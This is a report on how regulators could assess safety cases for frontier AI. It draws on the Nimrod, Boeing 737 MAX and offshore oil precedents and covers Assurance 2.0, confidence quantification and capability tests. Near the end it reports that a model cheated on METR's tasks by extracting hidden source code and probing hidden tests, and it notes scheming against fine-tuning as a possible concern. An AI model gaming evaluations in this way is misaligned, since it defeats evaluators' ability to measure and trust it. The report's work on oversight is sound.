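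Haddon-Cave nonetheless regards safety cases as invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them but make them much shorter, stop outsourcing them to industry, and give front-line operators and maintainers a major part in writing them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government's response focused on a new military aviation authority, airworthiness management and the ministry's relationship with industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

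The advice against outsourcing needs care when applied to AI. The ministry operated the Nimrod, so writing the case in-house would have involved the people who knew the aircraft best. An AI developer usually builds and runs its own model, so a case written by its engineers would already involve the people who know the model best. A regulator that wrote the case would later have to judge its own work.

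### Boeing 737 MAX

The Nimrod's reviewers could have found the fatal hazard, but in the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, important officials did not receive the information they needed. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

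The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States, but it delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. It reviewed Boeing's safety analyses rather than a safety case in the British sense. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch. The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to make its own assessment of how Boeing proposed to certify it.

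Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and Boeing did not tell the FAA. An official could have questioned the assumption anyway, but the test result would have made the question hard to avoid. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information of this kind to the FAA. It also requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on the agency's behalf.

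A government that reviews AI models could easily repeat this mistake. A developer may run many internal tests and cite only some of them in its safety case. Unless assessors can ask for the rest, including results that count against the developer's argument, they will judge only the evidence the developer chose to show them.

### What changed when HSE reviewed offshore safety cases

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) examines the early effects of the regime that Cullen had recommended. It covers roughly the first two years, in which companies submitted cases for 216 existing installations. HSE's assessors sent companies formal notes about problems with their cases, ranked by severity. By the end of March 1995, they had sent 13 notes about problems that a company had to solve before HSE could accept its case, and 575 about problems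 that might prevent acceptance.

HSE then examined how companies had responded in a limited number of cases. About 10% of the notes led to tangible improvements, such as changes to equipment or significant changes to management, while 45% led to a clearer argument and 45% to extra information. For example, the owner of one floating production platform replaced six mooring lines, and the owner of a drilling rig agreed to add heat protection to the routes to its lifeboats. Another rig owner, who had failed to show that the risks to workers were tolerable, withdrew the case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. The major changes that HSE lists cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

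The figure of one note in ten leaves out clarification, which has some value because an assessor cannot judge an argument that nobody can follow. HSE suspects that its indirect effect was at least as large, because companies that expect a regulator to probe their work have a reason to do it thoroughly. It admits that this effect is hard to measure.

In the evaluation, HSE also estimated the effect on risk, using 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures to compare risk before and after the planned improvements. The predicted number of deaths across all 13 fell by about 70%, from four a year before the work to 1.19 after it. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. On a small, normally unmanned installation, the predicted risk to a person continuously exposed there was 5.2 in 1,000 a year, the highest of the 13, and the planned work did not change it. This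 installation barely affected the total because HSE counted at most seven people on board.

These are predictions by the operators and their contractors, who had an interest in showing that their plans would work. HSE chose the 13 cases because they had usable data, so they may not represent the industry. Much of the work also had other causes, including commercial ones. HSE acknowledges these limits and does not credit the regulations alone. It estimates that compliance cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

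Major disasters are too rare for accident records to show quickly whether reviews reduce them. Suppose an industry has a one in twenty chance of a disaster each year, and reviews halve it. The chance of ten years without a disaster would then rise from about 60% to about 78%. Ten such years would be likely with or without reviews, so a government could learn very little from them about whether its reviews work.

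### What practitioners think

HSE commissioned Aberdeen University to interview managers at 21 companies that had to submit safety cases. Most approved of the regulations, though many found the process too bureaucratic. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve gave the main credit to Cullen's report. The researchers also surveyed 1,102 offshore workers, and 72% felt more confident that risks were being managed or reduced now that every installation needed an accepted safety case. More than a fifth of the workers wrongly believed that HSE was responsible for producing the cases, so some of this confidence may have rested on a misunderstanding. Confidence is also weak evidence of safety, since the Nimrod's safety case had reassured people too.

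Later research has not filled the gap. Buhl and colleagues cite a 2017 study for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, on what it means for assurance cases to "work", as evidence that practitioners view safety cases favourably. (An assurance case is the same kind of argument, but it can also cover security or reliability.) They cite a 2021 paper by Habli and co-authors for the lack of empirical evidence. Habli is a safety researcher at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so the admission does not come from an opponent. Outcome data are scarce partly because the harms are rare, and partly because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same plant without a review.

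### Faulty arguments and their readers

Researchers can also examine safety arguments without waiting for an accident. In 2006, William Greenwell and co-authors searched a few real ones for logical fallacies. They combined their findings with a survey of fallacies in general argument to produce a classification for engineers who write or review safety cases without training in logic. The faults include leaving out important evidence and drawing a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Such a study can show that bad inferences get into finished documents, but the sample was too small to give a reliable rate. An argument can also contain a fallacy even though the system is safe.

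The same faults have appeared in AI. Feakins and colleagues examined AISI researchers' argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The argument's diagram connects one claim, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, directly to the evidence, with no reasoning to show why that evidence is enough.

The diagram probably made the gap easier to see here, but practitioners have warned that diagrams can mislead. Haddon-Cave has seen some that were yards long, and he thinks people find false comfort in the complexity. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York whose advice Haddon-Cave recommends, warns that colourful linked charts give authors and readers too much confidence, and that nobody can judge an argument by counting its boxes. Kelly also notes that organisations often have people who can build a safety case but lack people who can challenge one. These are the opinions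 of experienced people, and they do not measure how many flaws a typical reviewer misses.

A controlled experiment could measure how well reviewers find flaws in a safety case. Researchers would plant known flaws in the case, then give one group of reviewers the argument as a diagram and another group the same argument in prose. They could also train some reviewers to recognise common fallacies. They would count the flaws each group found and its false alarms, since a reviewer who objected to everything would find every flaw. A government could run such a test on its own assessors fairly cheaply before relying on them, but the test would not show how they would perform against flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

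### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The Nimrod inquiry supports her view. Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases as "self-fulfilling prophesies" whose writers argued that the equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. John McDermid and Kelly, two York researchers whose concerns he shares, suggest a more modest top claim, that "the risks are controlled", with a list of the areas that still need work. The list would at least give the writer a place to report unfavourable findings.

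Defenders of safety cases reply that the author's bias matters less if an assessor's job is to prove the author wrong. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, and it made no difference, so appointing someone to the role is evidently not enough. A sceptical assessor can get results, as HSE's did offshore with the mooring lines and lifeboat routes. At Boeing, a sceptical official would still have needed the results of the simulator test. Piper Alpha is harder to fit into this dispute because its inspectors had no written argument to challenge. A claim that the permit system worked would have given them something specific to test, for instance by watching a change of shift. Leveson's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a safety case that nobody has seriously challenged, but a weaker reason to do without safety cases.

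Such an attack could take the form of a "risk case" against the system, written by outside experts, as Clymer and colleagues propose. Feakins and colleagues criticise this proposal because the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, but they also note that those risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence against a risk case that a decision-maker would read alongside a safety case.

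Feakins and colleagues' stronger objection is that much of the AI literature treats a safety case as something a developer writes once the model is finished, to justify releasing it. An aircraft engine is safe because its engineers reduced the risks throughout its design, and passing the final tests is only part of the argument for its safety. If an AI developer starts its safety case after training, it can most easily collect whatever evidence supports release, which is how paper safety begins. HSE had a related problem offshore, where some companies submitted their design safety cases so late that its comments could have little effect on the project. It found that more detailed cases tended to arrive later.

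## How reviewers judge an argument and the confidence it deserves

Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to ask two questions about an argument, and both apply to every step in it. The first is whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the claim above them. The second is whether the evidence supports the sub-claims. A step that passes the first test is valid, and an assessor can check this by reading carefully, without any data. Judging the evidence requires someone who knows how the developer produced it.

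### Does the conclusion follow?

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through the AISI researchers' argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues had found a claim in this argument joined to its evidence with no reasoning in between. The argument's top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. One branch covers conventional attacks and the other covers novel ones. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer relies on spotting such attacks after release and withdrawing the model in time.

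Barrett and colleagues expanded the branch on novel attacks with invented details. In their example, the developer claims it needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. Three sub-claims support this: monitoring detects every new type within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and the company takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

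One, five and one make seven, but the step is valid only if each stage begins the moment the previous one ends. If a manager waits two days to call a meeting, all three sub-claims can be true while the total comes to nine days. Barrett and colleagues require the developer to state this assumption as a "side-claim" so that the assessor can question it directly.

Another step uses past losses to predict future ones. The developer argues that because no novel attack has ever caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, a novel attack that uses AI will not either. An assessor should ask whether attacks by people are a good guide to attacks with AI. The historical losses also start from the day of detection, so they leave out any damage the attackers did before then. An assessor could find that gap without knowing anything about hacking. Barrett and colleagues point out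 that their example considers only financial harm.

They use Assurance 2.0, a method from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. All the uncertainty is then in the side-claims and in the lowest claims, which rest directly on evidence. Even a deductive argument can go wrong if a word changes its meaning between the lower and higher claims. For example, Barrett and colleagues say a developer might define "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker, more strictly at the top of the argument than at the bottom.

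### Does the evidence support it?

Evidence supports a claim only to a degree, because no measurement makes a claim certain. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers decide whether the evidence has enough weight and, if it does, treat the claim as true for the rest of the argument. A claim can be highly probable even when the evidence for it has little weight. Suppose an assessor was 90% sure that a company would shut down a dangerous model, and 92% sure after watching a drill. The assessor already had nearly all of that confidence before the drill. One measure of weight is therefore how much the evidence changes the claim's probability, which here is two percentage points.

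A second piece of evidence raises confidence most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor is 60% sure of a claim after one test, and expects a second test to succeed 90% of the time if the claim is true. If the assessor puts the overall chance of success, whether or not the claim is true, at 60%, a success raises confidence to 90%. If the overall chance is 85%, because the second test closely resembles the first, a success raises confidence only to about 64%. Barrett and colleagues apply this idea to attack monitoring, which might draw on criminals' web forums and reports from companies' security teams. The second source adds little if both pick up the same attacks.

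*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) does not say how much weight the evidence must have. Barrett and colleagues suppose that this depends on the system and how dangerous it is, so a regulator would have to set its own levels.

### Recording and answering doubts

A reviewer can raise specific doubts, called defeaters, about different parts of a step in the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, a past attack that went unnoticed for weeks could rebut the claim that monitoring detects every new attack within a day. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, for instance that the developer tested its monitoring only on attacks its own staff had invented. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim. For example, a perfect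 shutdown drill may not show how a real shutdown would go if the staff knew it was a drill and the company had no revenue at stake.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, has reviewers record these doubts and their treatment inside the safety case. Once a reviewer attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. Someone then investigates. If the defeater is wrong, the claim regains its support and the record stays in the file. If the defeater is right, the developer must change the system or the argument. A minor doubt that nobody can remove may remain as a "residual doubt" if someone assesses its likelihood and possible harm and explicitly accepts the risk. If the investigation settles nothing, the claim stays unsupported.

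These rules put the burden on the developer, as affirmative safety does. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to reach the point where "we are confident no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". Reviewers can also raise defeaters against defeaters, and *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to record several such layers. The paper's method also allows eliminative argumentation, in which the author of a safety case starts from the reasons why the top claim could be false and tries to refute them all.

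Accepting a residual doubt is hard when the danger is new. In the cyber example, the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can assess an unknown kind of attack in advance. If the assessor doubts that the monitoring would always work within a day, someone must estimate how much harm an unknown attack would do in the extra time before the assessor can accept that doubt as minor. The monitoring was meant to make that estimate unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for this risk assessment. They suggest more emphasis on resilience, with the developer arguing that society could withstand the harm even without foreseeing its form.

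Barrett and colleagues want three groups to search for defeaters in turn: the team that writes the case, colleagues who did not work on it, and outsiders such as government agencies. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer and the challengers to the prosecution, and say the two sides' opposite biases should largely cancel out. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. But challengers can correct the developer's bias only if they see the evidence, which the FAA's officials lacked in Boeing's case.

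*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a confidence score based on how many doubts, or "defeaters", reviewers have resolved. A score of 9|10 means that they identified ten and resolved nine. The score doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds, so a case would score 9|10 whether the remaining doubt was trivial or fatal. A developer could also raise the score by inventing easy objections to its own case and resolving them. *Assurance 2.0* makes confidence depend on the severity of the doubts as well as their number, which leaves the assessor to judge severity.

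### A worked example with numbers

Buhl and colleagues' illustrative objective is a chance below one in ten million a year that a model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. A developer might hope to show this from a record of safe operation. If such events happen at random at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, the developer needs enough event-free years to make this chance 5% or less, so *rT* must be at least about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

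For a rate of one in ten million, *T* is about 30 million system-years. The objective covers the model and all its users together, so a year in which a million copies run still counts as one system-year. Even with a hundred comparable models, each deployed separately, reaching that total would take 300,000 years without an event. A single year without an event rules out only rates above about three a year. A safe record therefore cannot show that the objective has been met, and the developer has to rely on an argument.

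Suppose the argument's top claim needs five sub-claims to be true: that the developer has listed every dangerous ability, has put the red lines in the right places, has tests that would reveal those abilities, has allowed for later improvements, and can keep the model's weights from being stolen. If an assessor is 95% sure of each sub-claim and the five are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

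The five sub-claims are unlikely to be independent, because the same team with the same blind spots may have worked on all of them. With 95% confidence in each, the confidence that all five are true is between 75% and 95%. It is 95% if whatever makes one false would make all five false, and 75% if no two can be false at once, because the five doubts of 5% then add up to 25%. (Adding the doubts is exact only in this second case. Barrett and colleagues wrongly write that it is exact when the doubts are independent.) Dependence matters more when confidence is lower. With 80% confidence in each sub-claim, the joint confidence would be 33% if they were independent, but it could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

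Confidence of 77% is far too low for this objective. Suppose that, if the argument is wrong, the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. A 23% chance of being wrong then contributes about 1 in 44,000 a year on its own, more than 200 times the objective of one in ten million. To meet the objective, the assessor's doubt about the whole argument would have to stay below one in a thousand. With five independent sub-claims, the assessor would have to be about 99.98% sure of each.

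Test results rarely justify such confidence. Suppose the developer shows that a model failed a hacking task in all 50 attempts. If the true success rate per attempt is *p*, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)^50, which equals 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. The result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 5.8%, at which a thousand attempts would produce about 58 successes. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower this limit to one in a thousand. These figures assume that the test attempts resemble those of real attackers, which depends on how the developer ran the tests.

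The developer could reasonably reply that an attacker would have to get through many more stages to kill a thousand people. That may be true, but it is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

### Why numerical confidence proved hard

Barrett and colleagues ran a similar calculation on the seven-day claim. They assigned invented probabilities of 60% to 90% to seven elements (the three links from evidence to sub-claims and the four side-claims). Multiplying these gave about 17% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts came to 150%, so Barrett and colleagues rounded the negative result up to zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven elements would need about 99.3%. The seven-day claim is only a small part of the cyber case, and Barrett and colleagues warn that even 95% could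 be too low for a high-risk system.

Much of the difficulty is in assigning probabilities to the lowest-level claims. To estimate how likely a company is to withdraw a profitable model within a day, an expert has to predict what its executives would do in an emergency that has not happened yet. Each additional uncertain claim also lowers the overall probability, so a developer who splits one vague step into four explicit ones may get a lower score even though the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues object that such corrections are ad hoc and subjective.

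A developer can raise overall confidence in a claim by offering more than one argument for it. If two independent arguments each had a 77% chance of holding, the chance that at least one held would be about 95%. But two arguments about the same model often rest on the same tests, and a flaw in those tests would undermine both.

To get more consistent numbers, Barrett and colleagues tried a variant of the Delphi method. In the usual version, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Without human experts available, Barrett and colleagues used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The rounds ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds.

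Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were known, but which had appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. They then asked the panel about eight defeaters that the AISI researchers had listed for the cyber case. The panel gave seven a 62% to 73% chance of being right, including the concerns that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and that developers have a financial reason not to shut a model down. It gave only 19% to the concern that a model might scheme to get around the fine-tuning used to test it. Across ten repeat runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was at most seven points.

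A regulator would value this repeatability because it could rerun the procedure to check a developer's figure. But a repeatable figure can still be wrong, since fifty instances of one model share the same training data and gaps in knowledge, whatever roles they play. The calibration result is also weaker than it sounds, because the panel improved its score by avoiding extreme probabilities. A forecaster can be well calibrated by staying near the average without being able to tell which events will happen. The panel's disagreements may be more useful, as it tended to be wrong more often on questions where its estimates varied widely, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to make these estimates, perhaps with help from language models.

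### Which doubts to investigate first

Reviewers seldom have time to pursue every doubt. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to begin with doubts, or "defeaters", that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the widest changes to the system or the case. They rank the rest by adding the probability that a defeater is right to the gain in confidence in the top-level claim if it proves wrong, then dividing the sum by the effort of investigating it. The team can weight each factor differently.

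They apply this to two doubts about the seven-day claim, again with invented values. The first is that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, with a probability of 0.75, a gain of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. The second is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure, with a probability of 0.65, a gain of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8. With equal weights, the scores are 1.38 and 0.85, so the team should look into detection first.

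Because the formula adds probability and gain, a doubt that is very likely to be right can score highly even if it hardly matters. A defeater with a probability of 0.9, no gain and an effort of 0.3 would score 3.0 and rank above both. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing how far the ranking depends on the weights, but multiplying probability by gain would avoid the problem more simply. Government assessors should also be wary of dividing by effort, because the doubts that take the most work to settle may be the ones the developer has avoided.

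### Can anyone trust a confidence figure?

In a 2017 study that Barrett and colleagues summarise, Graydon and Holloway examined proposed methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. They found that some could give implausible results, and that the methods' supporters usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them by experiment or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into use. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion.

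Bloomfield and Rushby think their method escapes the criticism because reviewers apply probabilities only after judging the argument sound, and because the calculations are deliberately cautious. Checking the logic first answers part of the objection, since it prevents a high number from hiding a broken argument, but it does not make the probabilities for the lowest claims more accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some of this. According to Barrett and colleagues, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that the absolute figures mean little and that people should use them only for comparison.

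*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a new way to calculate confidence that accounts for how independent and diverse the sub-claims are. This addresses a weakness that Barrett and colleagues found in the older formulas, which treated every sub-claim as independent. Reviewers would still have to supply credible probabilities for the lowest claims.

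Barrett and colleagues concluded that the numbers are useful mainly for comparing versions of an argument and deciding what to examine next. An assessor could change the confidence in one sub-claim and see how much the total changes. If a large change barely affects the total, the assessor can spend the time on other parts of the argument. The calculation can guide the review, but it is too weak a basis for approving or refusing a system.

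### What standard should the developer have to meet?

In some industries, technical standards set how much assurance is enough. Barrett and colleagues mention ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, which require more rigorous safety work where the risk is higher. They know of no equivalent for frontier AI, so a government would have to choose its own standard of proof.

A government review would need to settle how much risk is acceptable and how sure the assessor must be that the risk is no greater than that. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow and has been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% success rate describes how far to trust the forecaster, not the weather itself. Acceptable risk can be defined by a numerical threshold, by comparison with an existing system, or by requiring risk to be as low as reasonably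 practicable (ALARP). "Compelling, comprehensible and valid" and the balance of probabilities describe how convincing the case must be.

The choice matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose a developer says it would take a dangerous model offline within a day, but has never tested this under commercial pressure. With a numerical threshold, the assessor has to use the worst figure the evidence allows. The evidence does not rule out that managers would keep the model running, so the assessor should give the shutdown plan no credit, and the developer fails unless the risk is still below the limit. This rule is clear and strict, but it gives the developer a strong incentive to fill the gap with an expert's guess, and the assessor then has to decide whether the guess counts as evidence.

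*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows a developer to put probabilities inside the claims. A developer could claim that the chance of a given loss is no more than a stated figure, rather than that there is no unacceptable risk. Barrett and colleagues note that a weaker claim of this kind may warrant more confidence than a sweeping one. The developer must also show in the argument where the figure comes from, so the assessor can challenge it there.

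Under ALARP, the assessor would ask what it would cost to obtain the missing evidence or make it unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. The developer would have to adopt this or an equally good measure unless the cost were grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An assessor can therefore use ALARP to demand useful measures even when nobody can calculate the total risk. But someone still has to estimate how much risk a measure would remove, and a developer can argue that the benefit is too uncertain to justify the expense. ALARP also needs to be combined with an upper limit on risk, since a developer might take every reasonable precaution and still have a model too dangerous to release.

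If a safety case compares a new model with an existing system, the assessor would look for the same evidence about the existing system. Buhl and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers often try to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. That works because there are many records of human driving. But an earlier AI model may have been on the market for only a few months, and perhaps nobody tested its shutdown plan either. The assessor could then conclude only that the new model is no worse in this respect, without knowing whether the old one was safe. If a regulator accepted each new model at up to 10% more risk than the last, the risk could grow to about 2.6 times its original level after ten models. Comparison also fails when a new model has a dangerous ability that the old one lacked.

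An assessor would respond differently under the Ministry of Defence's standard, which requires an argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The assessor would record the untested shutdown plan as a defeater and ask whether the rest of the argument is convincing without that plan. If it is not, the case goes back to the developer. An assessor can also reject a case that is impossible to follow, even if its conclusion might be true. The standard can become stricter as models grow more dangerous, since the ministry told contractors in its 2007 text to match the argument to the risk.

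A weakness of relying on assessors' judgement is that two competent assessors may find different things compelling. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the evaluator write a "sentencing statement" giving the reasons for a judgement. In Barrett and colleagues' adaptation for the cyber safety case, the evaluator states that the reasoning runs clearly from evidence to claim, describes how they explored doubts, and identifies what evidence could have proved the claim wrong. Other assessors could then see where they disagree, which is hard when they have only a verdict.

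The balance of probabilities is the usual standard in civil courts, where a party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not. An assessor who applied it might approve the model despite the untested shutdown plan, if the rest of the evidence made the safety claim more likely true than not. The developer in the worked example, with its 77% confidence, would pass. This standard makes sense when a wrong decision for either side would be about equally bad. It is a poor fit for a risk of a thousand deaths, because an assessor could approve a model despite believing there was a 49% chance that the safety claim was false.

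## Judging evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Developers have relied mainly on inability arguments, which need no protections around the model. In 2024, AISI thought capability tests were enough to rule out risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, because models were then too weak to pose them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known written version of an inability argument. Barrett and colleagues later worked through this cyber argument, in which the developer relies on tests for the branch on conventional attacks.

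### Threat models, proxy tasks, results and margin

The developer begins with threat models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the next tier of skill, the "cybersecurity apprentice".

The template by Goemans and colleagues lets the developer test only the easiest scenarios, because a model that fails at these is unlikely to succeed at anything harder. This reasoning holds only if scenarios that are easy for people are also easy for models, which is not always true. An assessor should ask which scenarios the developer left out and why. The national cyber security agency should also check the list of scenarios, because governments keep some methods of attack secret. If the agency knows of an easier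 route to serious harm that is missing from the list, the assessor should reject the case. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template covers attackers who become more skilled, but not attackers who use a model to strike more often or on a larger scale, or models that act on their own.

Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. A failure is evidence of inability only if the exercise is no harder than the matching part of a real attack. The developer also needs a pass mark, and the best way to set one is to measure how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. These volunteers may lack a criminal's motivation, so even this baseline is approximate.

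Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to pick tasks the model performs badly on. An assessor should therefore ask for the whole pool of tasks the developer considered, the raw scores of the people tested, and the date on which the developer fixed the pass mark. The assessor should reject the case if the developer changed the pass mark without a good reason after the results came in, or if the pass mark rests on neither human data nor an outside expert's estimate.

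The developer then runs the tests and shows that the model stays below the pass mark. The test set-up has to match the threat. A skilled attacker could build an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and take many steps by itself, and that might do more than a person chatting with the model. If the threat model includes such an attacker, an assessor should reject results from chat alone. The developer also has to show that the testers made no material errors and brought out the model's full ability.

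The last step is to check the safety margin. Testers cannot know what tools other people keep private, or what training data a hostile state holds. Goemans and colleagues address both problems with "sufficiently conservative" thresholds, but they give no rule for how conservative to be. An assessor can ask the developer to state the margin in the units of the test and compare it with past gains. Suppose the pass mark is 50% of the tasks, the new model solves 35%, and better prompts and tools added 20 points to the previous model's score in the year after its release. The 15-point margin is then too small, so the developer has to find another argument or shorten the period the case covers.

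### Automated tasks

Automated tests are easy to repeat and allow direct comparisons between models, but their results can depend heavily on how testers score them. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

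GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

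A developer arguing that its model lacks a capability would prefer the lowest score. But a model that can find hidden source code has shown a skill that matters for hacking, so scoring the attempt as a failure discards evidence of danger. Scoring it as a success is also wrong, because the model did not do the task. An assessor should ask for the result under each scoring rule. If the safety claim holds under one rule and fails under another, the developer should fix the tasks and run them again.

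METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but it depends on the other scores, so a safety case would have to present and defend them as evidence.

### Simulated attacks

Testing whether a model can find a single flaw doesn't show whether it can carry out a whole attack. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with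 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty hardly matters to an inability claim about networks of this kind, because a single success refutes the claim. The small number of attempts matters far more when a model fails every time. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, ten failures in ten attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and an attacker with a one-in-four chance of success would keep trying.

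An assessor can learn more from the average number of steps a model completes than from how many attacks it finishes. A model that completes 22 of 32 steps but never finishes may be one improvement away from finishing, while a model that stops at step three is probably much further off.

The reason for a failure also matters. Claude Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so AISI drew no firm conclusion about its ability to attack industrial systems. A developer's report that mentioned only the failure would have been misleading.

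Simulations can also overstate a model's capability. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not conclude the same about well-defended ones. A developer could fairly argue for the narrower claim that its model cannot attack well-defended networks, but it would need a test with defenders to support that claim.

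### Human trials

Neither automated tasks nor simulations show what a person can do with a model's help. This is the central question in biology, because much of the work is manual. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of such help. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence.

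The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The trial had so few successes that its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds was only about 36%. An assessor should reject a safety case in which the developer cites "no significant difference" from such a trial as proof that a model gives no help.

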